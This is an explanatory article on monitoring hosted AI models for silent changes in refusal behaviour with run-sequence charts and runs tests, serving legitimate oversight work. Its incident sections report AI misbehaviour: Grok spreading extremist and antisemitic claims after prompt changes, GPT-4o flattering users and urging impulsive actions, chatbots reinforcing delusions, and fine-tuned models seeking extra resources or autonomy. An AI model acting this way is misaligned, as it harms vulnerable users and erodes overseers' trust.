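# Detecting silent changes in a hosted AI model's safety behaviour with run-sequence charts and runs tests

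## Background: hosted models, run-sequence charts and runs tests

A hosted AI model is one that people can reach only through its provider's servers, either in a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can change the model at any time without changing the name that users type. Such a change may affect how readily the model refuses harmful requests. An outsider can check for this by sending the same requests repeatedly, scoring the answers, and looking at the scores in time order. Factories have monitored their production lines in a similar way since the 1920s. Two of the simplest tools for this are the run-sequence plot, a graph of measurements in time order, and the runs test, which checks whether the order looks random.

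### Endpoints, aliases and pinned versions

An endpoint is the named address at which a provider serves a model, and developers put that name in their requests. Some names are aliases, which the provider can move from one version of a model to another. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias gpt-5.6 routed requests to gpt-5.6-sol. If OpenAI later points it to another model, every program that uses the alias will get that model without any change to the program's code. A pinned version is a name that the provider intends to keep attached to one fixed model.

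A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or pinned. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned. Anthropic promises that the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay constant for the life of a pinned name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and these changes occasionally produce what the company describes as minor differences in behaviour. The safety classifiers are a particular problem for anyone measuring refusals, because they are separate filters that can block a request or an answer. A provider could therefore change the refusal rate by adjusting a filter, without changing the weights.

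In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models, using only public documents and ordinary API access. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, five documented a name that customers could pin, and two published a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the company's safety evaluation. The model name returned with an answer is the provider's own assertion. These counts measure disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still keep careful private records.

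Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see, including a change to a classifier or routing rule. The term "silent change" is slightly wider and covers any unannounced change in what an endpoint returns, including one caused by a fault that the provider has not noticed.

Outside users have little to go on besides a model's answers. Researchers can detect some changes by reading a model's internal activity, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that API users do not have that access. Asking the model about itself does not help either, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the self-description. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists several possible reasons for a difference in the answers, including new weights, a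 modified safety policy, a change in the serving system, and randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can refuse a request in the morning and comply with it in the afternoon.

### Refusal rates and the limits of a release test

The refusal rate is the share of answers to a stated set of probes that a judge scores as refusals. A probe is a fixed prompt that the monitor sends repeatedly, and the judge is the model or rule that does the scoring. The rate means very little unless the set of probes is stated. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several hosted models to repeat Wikipedia text about politics, religion, abortion and similar topics, and found average refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. Most readers would count a refusal there as overcaution. Kaplan includes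 a set of 35 plainly harmful requests, to which a refusal is the right answer. On probes of that sort, a healthy refusal rate stays near 100% and a fall is the concern.

Suppose a monitor scores a model's answers to 200 harmful requests a day for 30 days. The model refuses 90% of them at first and 86% from day 16. Average refusals fall from 180 a day to 172, so the model fails to refuse eight more harmful requests a day. But chance alone typically moves a day's count by four or five in either direction, so the change can't be detected from any single day's count.

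A safety test at release cannot catch this, because it measures one version in one configuration on one occasion. Its result applies to a later month only if nothing relevant has changed since, which an outsider cannot verify. There was early reason to doubt that hosted models stay the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers was 84% in its March 2023 version and 51% in its June version. Repeating the safety test once is better than nothing, but the monitor needs a series of readings to tell when a change came and how far apart two readings of an unchanged model would normally fall.

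### The run-sequence plot

*Run-Sequence Plot*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the graph by its two axes. The vertical axis shows the measured value, and the horizontal axis shows its index (1, 2, 3 and so on) in the order the measurements were taken. For the invented series, the refusal rate is plotted against the day number.

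NIST's *RUN SEQUENCE PLOT* (1997), a page from the manual for the statistics program Dataplot, plots about 70 yields from a manufacturing process against sequence number, on a scale from 20 to 80. If the equipment had begun to wear halfway through such a series, the later points would sit lower than the earlier ones, and an engineer could see roughly when the decline began. A histogram of the same yields would include the low values but would not show when they occurred.

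NIST ties the run-sequence plot to four assumptions that analysts often make about measurements: that they behave like random drawings, from a fixed distribution, with a common location and a common scale. "Random drawings" means that one measurement carries no information about the next, so a high refusal rate on Monday does not make a high one on Tuesday more likely. A fixed distribution means that the possible values and their probabilities stay the same throughout. Location is the typical level of the series, such as a 90% refusal rate, and scale is the size of the scatter around that level. Together, the assumptions amount to a simple model in which each measurement equals a constant plus a random error.

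A fixed distribution implies a common location and a common scale, but listing them separately is useful because either can change while the other stays the same. If a provider served two versions of a model on alternate days, with refusal rates of 80% and 100%, the average refusal rate would stay at 90% while the day-to-day scatter grew.

Shifts in location and scale, and outliers, are usually easy to see on the plot. In NIST's sample graph, for example, the level moves up for the last third of the data. Gentler patterns are harder to judge by eye. NIST's *How can I tell if there was drift in the measurement process?* examines pressure and temperature measurements whose errors seem to slope slightly over time, and concludes that the slope is probably not real because it is small compared with the ordinary scatter. It then adds an artificial drift of 0.3 units per measurement, and a strong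 trend appears. People can easily disagree about cases between these two, and NIST warns that without critical judgment "you can see things that aren't there or miss things that are". A numerical test gives people a way to settle such disagreements.

### Runs and random order

The word "run" now changes its meaning. In "run-sequence plot" it refers to the order in which someone took the measurements. In "runs test" a run is an unbroken stretch of identical outcomes, or, in the wording of the University of Saskatchewan's *Runs Test*, a "maximal succession" of them. Take ten scored answers, with R for a refusal and C for a compliance:

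R R R C R R C C R R

The five runs are RRR, C, RR, CC and RR. DescTools' *Runs Test for Randomness*, the documentation for a package of statistical functions, describes a shortcut for counting them, which is to add one to the number of places where the outcome changes, here four.

To find runs in daily refusal rates, the analyst first draws a centre line through the series, typically at the median, and marks each day as above or below it. A run is a stretch of consecutive days on the same side of the line.

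Random order here means that, given how many marks of each kind there are, every arrangement of them is equally likely. For a short series, one can list all the arrangements. For example, three days above the line and three below can fall in 20 different orders.

| Number of runs | Arrangements out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 |

Four runs is the most common result. Two runs means three days on one side followed by three on the other, as happens when the level shifts halfway through. Six runs means the days alternate between sides every time. In a longer series, random order produces such extreme counts far less often. The runs test calculates how rare the observed count would be if the order were random.

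Too few runs suggest that the level has shifted or is drifting, since neighbouring days tend to fall on the same side of the line. Too many runs suggest alternation, as when the provider serves two versions on alternate days. A factory can produce the same pattern if residue from a good batch spoils the next one. NIST's glossary entry *Runs Test* describes the idea as checking whether the sequence oscillates "too fast or too slow".

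An unusual number of runs does not identify its cause. Software documentation from the University of Oslo lists autocorrelation (a correlation between measurements and earlier ones in the same series), trend and periodicity among the possible causes of a non-random order. The analyst also has to check the plot for the direction of a change, because a rise and a fall of the same shape produce the same number of runs. The test does not assess whether the level is acceptable, so a model that refuses half of all harmful requests, with ordinary day-to-day scatter, will pass.

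### Where the test comes from

The test is named after Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, who devised it for a different problem, comparing two groups of measurements (*On a Test Whether Two Samples are from the Same Population*, 1940). The procedure pools the groups, sorts all the values by size, labels each value with its group, and counts the runs of labels. If both groups come from one population, the labels should be well mixed. If one group tends to have larger values, its labels bunch together at one end and the number of runs drops.

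The two-sample test sorts measurements by size and labels them by group, while the test for random order sorts them by time and labels them as above or below the centre line. In both cases, the null hypothesis makes every arrangement of the labels equally likely, so both tests use the same distribution of runs, and the table of 20 arrangements also applies to two groups of three measurements. Some later accounts have the history backwards. For example, *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020) describes the 1940 test as a one-sample test that others extended to two samples.

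The order test is the useful form for monitoring. The DescTools documentation advises against the two-sample form when more than one or two values tie between the groups, and refusal counts out of 200 would tie very often. It also says better tests exist for comparing samples.

### Has anyone used it on refusals?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a runs test, or a run chart with a centre line, to a hosted model's refusals. Providers or their larger customers may do so privately.

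Dai and colleagues come closest. Their system, AI Watchman, re-sends its Wikipedia prompts about every two weeks and charts the share of refusals by date, and it detected changes that the companies had not announced. They draw no centre line and count no runs, and their published series are too short for a runs test to have helped much. The longest one for a chat model, DeepSeek in English, has six dates between June and August 2025, with refusal rates of 2.60%, 2.52%, 2.49%, 2.52%, 2.54% and 4.66%. The median is 2.53%, so the readings fall above, below, below, below, above and above it, which makes three runs. By the table, 6 of the 20 possible orders have three or fewer runs, so this count is no evidence of a change. The last reading is almost double the others, but the run count uses only its position above the median, not its size. That reading came from an incomplete batch of 1,480 items,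 where the earlier dates had 3,774, so the rise may reflect which items were in the batch rather than a change in the model.

*ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to the same 1,000 questions three times a day, an early example of a dense series from a hosted model. *Provider-Side Safety Drift* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends sending between fifty and a few hundred borderline prompts every day and tracking the refusal rate in each category, which would produce almost the data a runs test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports a method for detecting changes from output text alone, demonstrated on 131 endpoints, though it targets any change in the model, not refusals in particular.

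Process-control charts have also been used in machine learning for medicine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulates a clinic that collects 100 chest X-rays a day, with the share of unsuitable images rising from at most 1% in the first month to between 2% and 4% in the second. A standard control chart, which signals when a point is too far from the average, was inefficient at detecting the days with more unsuitable images. However, the points after day 30 fell consistently on one side of the mean, and a run count detects such long stretches.

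The case for using runs to analyse refusals therefore has to draw on both the statistics of runs and studies of how models change. Comparing results with the 20 equally likely orders is valid only if an unchanged model, probed daily, produces its high and low days in random order, and that assumption needs checking.

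## How hosted models change without notice

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists possible causes of silent changes: further training, altered instructions, compressed weights, new hardware, lighter substitute models at busy times, and sabotage by an insider. The researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly and flagged dozens of changes in about four months. Different causes take effect at different speeds and affect different shares of the traffic, so they produce different patterns in a series of refusal rates.

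### Causes and patterns

| Cause | What the provider changes | Likely pattern in daily refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The model behind the name | Step, or ramp if the rollout takes days |
| System prompt | The hidden instructions placed before each user's message | Step, or short excursion if soon reversed |
| Added filter | A separate program that blocks requests or answers | Step, only on the topics it covers |
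| Compressed weights | The precision of the stored numbers, to save money | Small step, or wider spread if used only at times |
| Server fault | Nothing on purpose | Excursion or mixture |
| Rerouted traffic | Which model or server handles a request | Mixture |

The rate in the invented series falls from 90% to 86% on day 16. This is a step, which appears when the provider switches all its traffic to a new version at once. If the provider instead moved a tenth of the traffic each day, the expected rate would fall by 0.4 percentage points a day for ten days, forming a ramp. Steps and ramps both produce few runs.

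An excursion is a temporary change in the refusal rate, and a daily chart can show it only if the monitor sends probes while it lasts. A monitor that sends all 200 probes at noon will miss a fault that lasts from 3 a.m. to 7 a.m. If the monitor spreads the probes evenly over 24 hours, about 33 of them will fall within those four hours. If the model refused none of those 33, the day's rate would drop to about 75%, which is obvious on the plot. The result of the runs test would barely change, because moving one day to the other side of the centre line changes the number of runs by at most two.

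When a change reaches only part of the traffic, the series shows a mixture. If a share *f* of the probes gets the changed version, the expected refusal rate is

(1 − *f*) × old rate + *f* × new rate.

A fall in the refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 86% could mean that the model now refuses less often for everyone, or that a faulty server handles 16% of the requests and refuses only 65% of those. If each probe reaches a server independently, a chart of daily totals cannot distinguish these cases. But if all of one day's probes tend to reach the same server, most days will stay near 90% and about one in six will drop to around 65%. This much wider spread would be obvious on the plot, but the runs test would probably not detect it because the bad days come in random order.

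Some rerouting depends on what the user writes. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*, OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to GPT-5 Instant in October 2025. Such a rule may affect a small share of all traffic but nearly all of a monitor's probes, because safety probes are deliberately about sensitive topics.

A daily total can also hide a change. If a new filter raises refusals on weapons requests and a new system prompt lowers refusals on fraud requests by the same amount, the total stays flat.

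None of the companies' accounts of the incidents below includes daily refusal rates, so one has to infer the patterns from the dates and the shares of traffic.

### Grok's instructions

Early on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling X users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them.

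The July incident lasted longer. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a code update reactivated a set of deprecated instructions, according to the xAI thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted antisemitic comments, and the update was live for 16 hours before the bot went offline. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

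Both dated incidents lasted less than a day. In July, a monitor would have caught the faulty version if it sent its probes at 9 a.m. Pacific time, but not if it sent them at 6 p.m. The probes would also have had to go to the bot on X, since a prompt written for that bot might not apply to requests through xAI's API. Even then, a refusal rate is a poor measure of such failures. If Grok had answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a paragraph about South Africa, a judge limited to the labels "refusal" and "compliance" would have had no label that fit well.

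Outsiders could not reliably identify the cause of the changes from public information. On the Friday before the July posts, Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, CBS News reported. An outsider who saw a jump on July 8 could easily have attributed it to those improvements. xAI also published Grok's system prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the published version history.

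### Faults in the servers

The best-documented server faults are three that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives dates for all three and the share of requests affected for one, a routing error. From August 5, this error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, to servers meant for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, and the fix reached all of its own platforms by September 16.

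For most of August, a series of 200 answers a day would not have revealed this fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, one or two probes a day would go to the wrong server. Even if the model refused none of those, refusals would fall by only about 1.4 a day, well within the normal daily variation. At 16%, about 32 probes a day would be misrouted, and the chart might show a change, depending on how differently the wrong servers handled harmful requests. Anthropic published nothing on that difference, since its account concerns the quality of answers in general.

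The other two faults began with deployments on August 25 and 26. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely fit the context, so a question in English might get an answer containing Thai characters. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and sometimes excluded the most probable next word. Its effects depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which looks like slightly more noise in a chart.

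Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began.

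All three faults lay in the systems that run the models, so pinning a model name offered no protection. The routing error also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A monitor on either platform would have had almost nothing to detect while customers of Anthropic's own API were getting worse answers.

Similar faults occurred in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their image understanding. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, since any test from those three days had measured a faulty configuration. A month earlier, Grok sent some users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite, according to the OECD incident database entry *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026).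 xAI called it a temporary bug.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, new training caused a change in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's updated version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

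A daily measure of sycophancy would probably have climbed for a day, stayed high over the weekend, fallen partway on Monday and returned to its old level on Tuesday or Wednesday. The plot would show this clearly if the change was large. The runs test would be likely to miss it, because five consecutive days above the median lower the expected number of runs in a 30-day series only from 16 to about 14, which is well within chance variation.

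None of OpenAI's required pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

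OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle effect. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, so such changes were routine. A chart of refusals might not have shown this update, because a model can become far more flattering and still refuse the same harmful requests.

### A reversal in two months

The sycophancy episode has known dates but no published measurements from before and after it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a different endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest. The study used the method of SpiralBench, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot feeds a user's delusions. A second model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user who opens with signs of mania, a conspiracy theory or a similar theme, and the conversation continues for 20 turns. GPT-5, acting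 as judge, marks each answer for four positive behaviours (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help) and four negative ones (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice), and rates the strength of each from 1 to 3.

SpiralBench's creator tested the endpoint in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues tested it again in early October with 14 of the benchmark's 30 opening messages, and compared the two sets of results for those 14. The endpoint showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and roughly ten times as much positive as negative in October.

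The October ratio depends on the judge. Two research assistants gave the October conversations an average of 5.05 points per turn for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, or about 2.6 to 1. The reversal therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain because the August conversations have no human grades.

The two test runs could also have differed in ways unrelated to the endpoint. For instance, the simulated user was also a hosted model, so it could have changed between August and October. Kirgis and colleagues compared a second endpoint, chatgpt-4o-latest, in the same way and found roughly the same behaviour in both months. A general change in the set-up should have affected both endpoints, so this result makes such a change less likely. However, GPT-4o's answers were so heavily negative that a modest change in the simulated user might not have shown.

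OpenAI's October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model is a likely cause. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares how often the August 15 and October 3 versions gave answers without disallowed content on sets of deliberately hard prompts.

| Prompt set | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Non-violent crime | 72.0% | 80.0% |
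| Violent crime | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The mental-health set covers delusions, psychosis and mania, much the same topics as SpiralBench. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT, so the endpoint should have received the update. Neither OpenAI nor Kirgis and colleagues make this connection, and the API does not always match the chat product. For example, GPT-4o scored 12.70 points of negative behaviour per turn through the API and 7.40 in ChatGPT.

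The table also shows that the choice of probes determines which changes a monitor can detect. One update moved the mental-health score by 65 percentage points and the extremism score by less than one. A monitor with only extremism probes would have correctly reported almost no change on that subject, but it would have missed the change on mental health.

It is debatable whether this was a silent change. OpenAI had told developers that the alias gpt-5-chat-latest would follow ChatGPT, and CIOL reported in October that OpenAI had announced on X an update to the model. However, OpenAI's developer changelog has no entry for a change to the alias between August and October 2025, so developers who relied on the changelog got no notice. OpenAI later logged updates to a similar alias, chat-latest, on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, but the entries do not describe how the model's behaviour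 changed.

With only two measurements, no one can tell whether the endpoint changed in one step on October 3 or gradually over seven weeks.

### Changes between named versions

The 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which people often cite as evidence of silent change, has the same two-point design. Besides the prime-number test, it included a fixed set of sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in its March version and 5% in its June version, so it had become more likely to refuse. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 2% to 8%.

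But OpenAI had given the two versions separate dated names and had announced the June release, so the study measured the difference between known versions and did not detect a secret change. It is still relevant to monitoring, because the undated name gpt-4 was an alias that moved from the older version to the newer one.

More recent releases differ by as much. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to successive models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced harmful content for fewer than 3% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 19% to 20%. For the text prompts, the share rose from about 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with GPT-5. Both newer models refused less often than their predecessors. Some of the difference may come from the raters, who numbered 17 in the first round and 12 in the second.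 Moving an alias between two such releases could produce a step several times larger than the four-point fall in the invented series.

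## Building a series of safety measurements worth charting

A monitor builds a series in six steps: choose the behaviour, write the probes, fix the settings, choose a schedule, score the answers, and store every raw answer. The early steps need the most care because nobody can repair them later. If a probe proves useless after a month, the monitor can't run a better one on last month's model.

### Choosing a behaviour and writing pairs of probes

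Refusal of harmful requests is a sensible behaviour to chart first, because a judge can score it fairly reliably and ordinary retraining can weaken it. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. Refusal rates on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, although nothing in the training data encouraged harm. These figures are rough, because Kaplan had not planned the comparisons and they rest on 35 requests.

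Each behaviour needs its own series. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained Qwen on harmful medical advice and scored it on seven kinds of behaviour together. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18. A combined score can also hide a change in one topic. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example, greatly changed the answers on mental health but barely changed those on extremism. However, splitting the probes by topic makes each rate less precise. With 200 answers and a refusal rate of 90%, the typical error in the daily rate is 2.1 points, but it rises to 4.7 points for each topic if the answers are split into five topics of 40. A reasonable compromise is to chart the total and store the topic with every answer, so that the monitor can split the series when something looks wrong.

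Every harmful probe should have a harmless partner that resembles it. "How do I get into my neighbour's house without anyone noticing?" could be paired with "How do I get into my own house when I've lost the key?" The monitor plots the two refusal rates separately. If both rise, the model has become more reluctant in general, which makes it less useful. A rise for the harmful requests alone is much better evidence of improved safety.

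In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 30%. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 41% and 12%, so frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. With only 21 models, though, a true correlation of 0.4 in either direction would also fit the data. The study also compares different models, and the two rates may be related differently within a single model as its provider retrains it.

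Providers adjust this balance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the classifiers around Fable 5.1 still block some benign or borderline requests as a precaution, but with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. If a provider adjusted a live endpoint in this way, the results on the harmless probes would probably change first.

The monitor should also label refusal separately from harm. Ford and colleagues had people rate answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, and a flat refusal and a helpful, harmless answer both scored 1. Because their raters flagged refusals separately, they could attribute the Claude models' low harm scores largely to frequent refusals.

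### Ceilings and ties

A probe that the model always refuses gives almost no information until there is a large change. Suppose an update halves the odds of refusal on every probe. The odds are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of compliance, so a refusal rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and halving them gives 4.5 to 1, or a refusal rate of 82%. The last column of the table divides the fall in refusal rate by the daily standard error (the typical error in a day's rate) for 200 answers at the old rate.

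| Refusal rate before | After | Fall in points | Fall in daily standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The same update would be obvious within a day on probes the model refuses 80% of the time, but nearly invisible on probes it refuses 99.9% of the time.

A ceiling also breaks the runs test, which needs points on both sides of the centre line. If the model refuses each of 200 probes 99.9% of the time, it will refuse all 200 on about 82% of days, or about 25 days in a 30-day month. The median is then 100%, so no day can lie above it and most days tie with it. Analysts commonly drop tied points before counting runs, which here would leave about five days, all below the line, so the test could not be run. They could instead mark each day as "all refused"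 or "not all refused" and count runs of those marks, but with so few days of the second kind the test would rarely detect a change.

Some ties with the median are unavoidable because refusal counts are whole numbers. With 200 answers at a 90% refusal rate, the median is 180 refusals, and about 9% of days will match it exactly. That is about three ties a month, which has little effect. With only 35 probes at a similar rate, about a fifth of days would tie.

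The monitor can avoid both problems by piloting the probes, for example by sending each candidate 20 times and keeping mainly those that the model refuses sometimes but not always. The pilot results should not serve as the baseline. A probe that the model refused 10 times out of 20 may have a true refusal rate of 65% and have scored low by chance, so the average over the chosen probes will tend to move when the real series begins. Kaplan dealt with a related problem by writing new questions after the preliminary run. Self-interest fell by about 18 points in that run and by 12 on the new questions.

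Borderline probes are rarely the requests people worry about most. A monitor may care more about whether the model ever explains how to make a nerve agent than about whether it refuses a vaguely worded question on lock-picking 60% or 70% of the time. Extreme requests belong in a small separate set, kept off the chart, where a person reads every answer that is not a refusal. Even if the model refuses all of 200 such requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

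### The variance of a fixed set of probes

Textbook control charts for percentages set their limits with the binomial formula, which gives the variance of the daily number of refusals as *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) for *n* answers with an average refusal rate *p*. The formula is right if the monitor draws new probes at random from a very large pool each day, or if every probe has the same chance of a refusal. A fixed set of probes with different chances of refusal meets neither condition.

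In a fixed set, each probe has its own refusal probability *p*ᵢ and contributes *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) to the variance. Take 100 probes, of which the model always refuses 90 and refuses the other 10 half the time. The average count is 95. The 90 certain probes contribute nothing and the others contribute 0.25 each, so the variance is 2.5. The binomial formula, applied to 100 answers at 95%, gives 4.75. The difference of 2.25 is the sum of the squared distances between each probe's own rate and the average:

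90 × (1 − 0.95)² + 10 × (0.5 − 0.95)² = 0.225 + 2.025 = 2.25.

The binomial formula therefore never underestimates the variance for independent answers to a fixed set of probes, and it overestimates the variance more when the probes differ more from each other.

Control limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average. The correct standard deviation of 1.58 puts the lower limit at 90.3 refusals, while the binomial value of 2.18 puts it at 88.5. If the model starts to comply with all 10 borderline probes every day, the count drops to 90 and stays there. The chart signals on the first day with the correct limit but never with the binomial one, because the count can't go below 90 while the model still refuses the other probes.

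The runs test uses neither formula, but daily scatter still affects how well it works, because a shift that is large compared with the scatter puts more of the later days on one side of the line.

Using fresh probes every day would prevent a provider from tuning the model to a known list, but it would also add 2.25 of variance purely from the random choice of probes. A fixed main set, with a second set held in reserve and sent once a month, keeps most of the protection against tuning and avoids most of the added variance.

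### Fixing the settings

The monitor has to hold constant everything that could change the answers apart from the model. That includes the endpoint's name, the platform, the account, the system prompt, the language, the maximum answer length, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Each probe should start a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. At a temperature of zero, most probes get the same answer every day. This removes much of the noise but also hides small changes in probability, except on prompts where two output tokens are almost equally likely.

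The amount of reasoning is the setting most likely to mislead. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice, then tested them for self-interest by checking whether they declined offers of more resources, access or autonomy than their task needed. The table compares each version with the one trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
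|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. In another experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid most of the difference, reducing it from 21 points to 5.

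Part of the explanation is a ceiling effect, because reasoning raised the score of the version trained on correct advice from 84% to 97%, leaving less room for differences. But that can't account for a gap of 30 points. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning can allow the original safety training to take effect again. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and larger models may behave differently.

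Given this result, a monitor needs two series, one with reasoning on and one with it off or at the lowest level the provider allows. The result also implies that a provider could cause a step in the refusal rate by reducing the default amount of reasoning, without changing the weights.

The limit on answer length matters for a similar reason. After fine-tuning on correct advice, Qwen ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions in one experiment, which the original model almost never did. Kaplan discarded those attempts and retried up to three times, but later found signs that the longest deliberations contained more of the drift, so discarding them probably hid some of it. A monitor should count "no answer" as a separate outcome and report its frequency.

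### Schedule and records

A daily schedule suits most purposes. The monitor sends every probe once a day, in shuffled order and spread over 24 hours, and keeps the same pattern of hours and weekdays throughout. It has to send the full set each time, because an incomplete round, such as AI Watchman's last round for DeepSeek, can look like a change in the model. If some probes fail because of a network error, the monitor should resend them the same day or mark the day as incomplete.

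Storing the raw answers costs almost nothing. Kaplan kept every reply with its reasoning, its length in tokens, the reason it ended, the judge's output and all the settings. A monitor of a hosted model should also record the time, the model name the provider returned and any error messages. A file of daily percentages alone is far less useful, because no one can rescore it, split it by topic or check whether the "refusals" on a strange day were really server faults.

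### How much an unchanged model varies

Before looking for changes, a monitor needs to know how far apart two readings of the same model can be. Kaplan measured this with a null test. Each version of each model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers had to be noise. On questions about self-interest, across 40 versions and configurations, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases for questions about accepting human oversight and in none for harmful requests.

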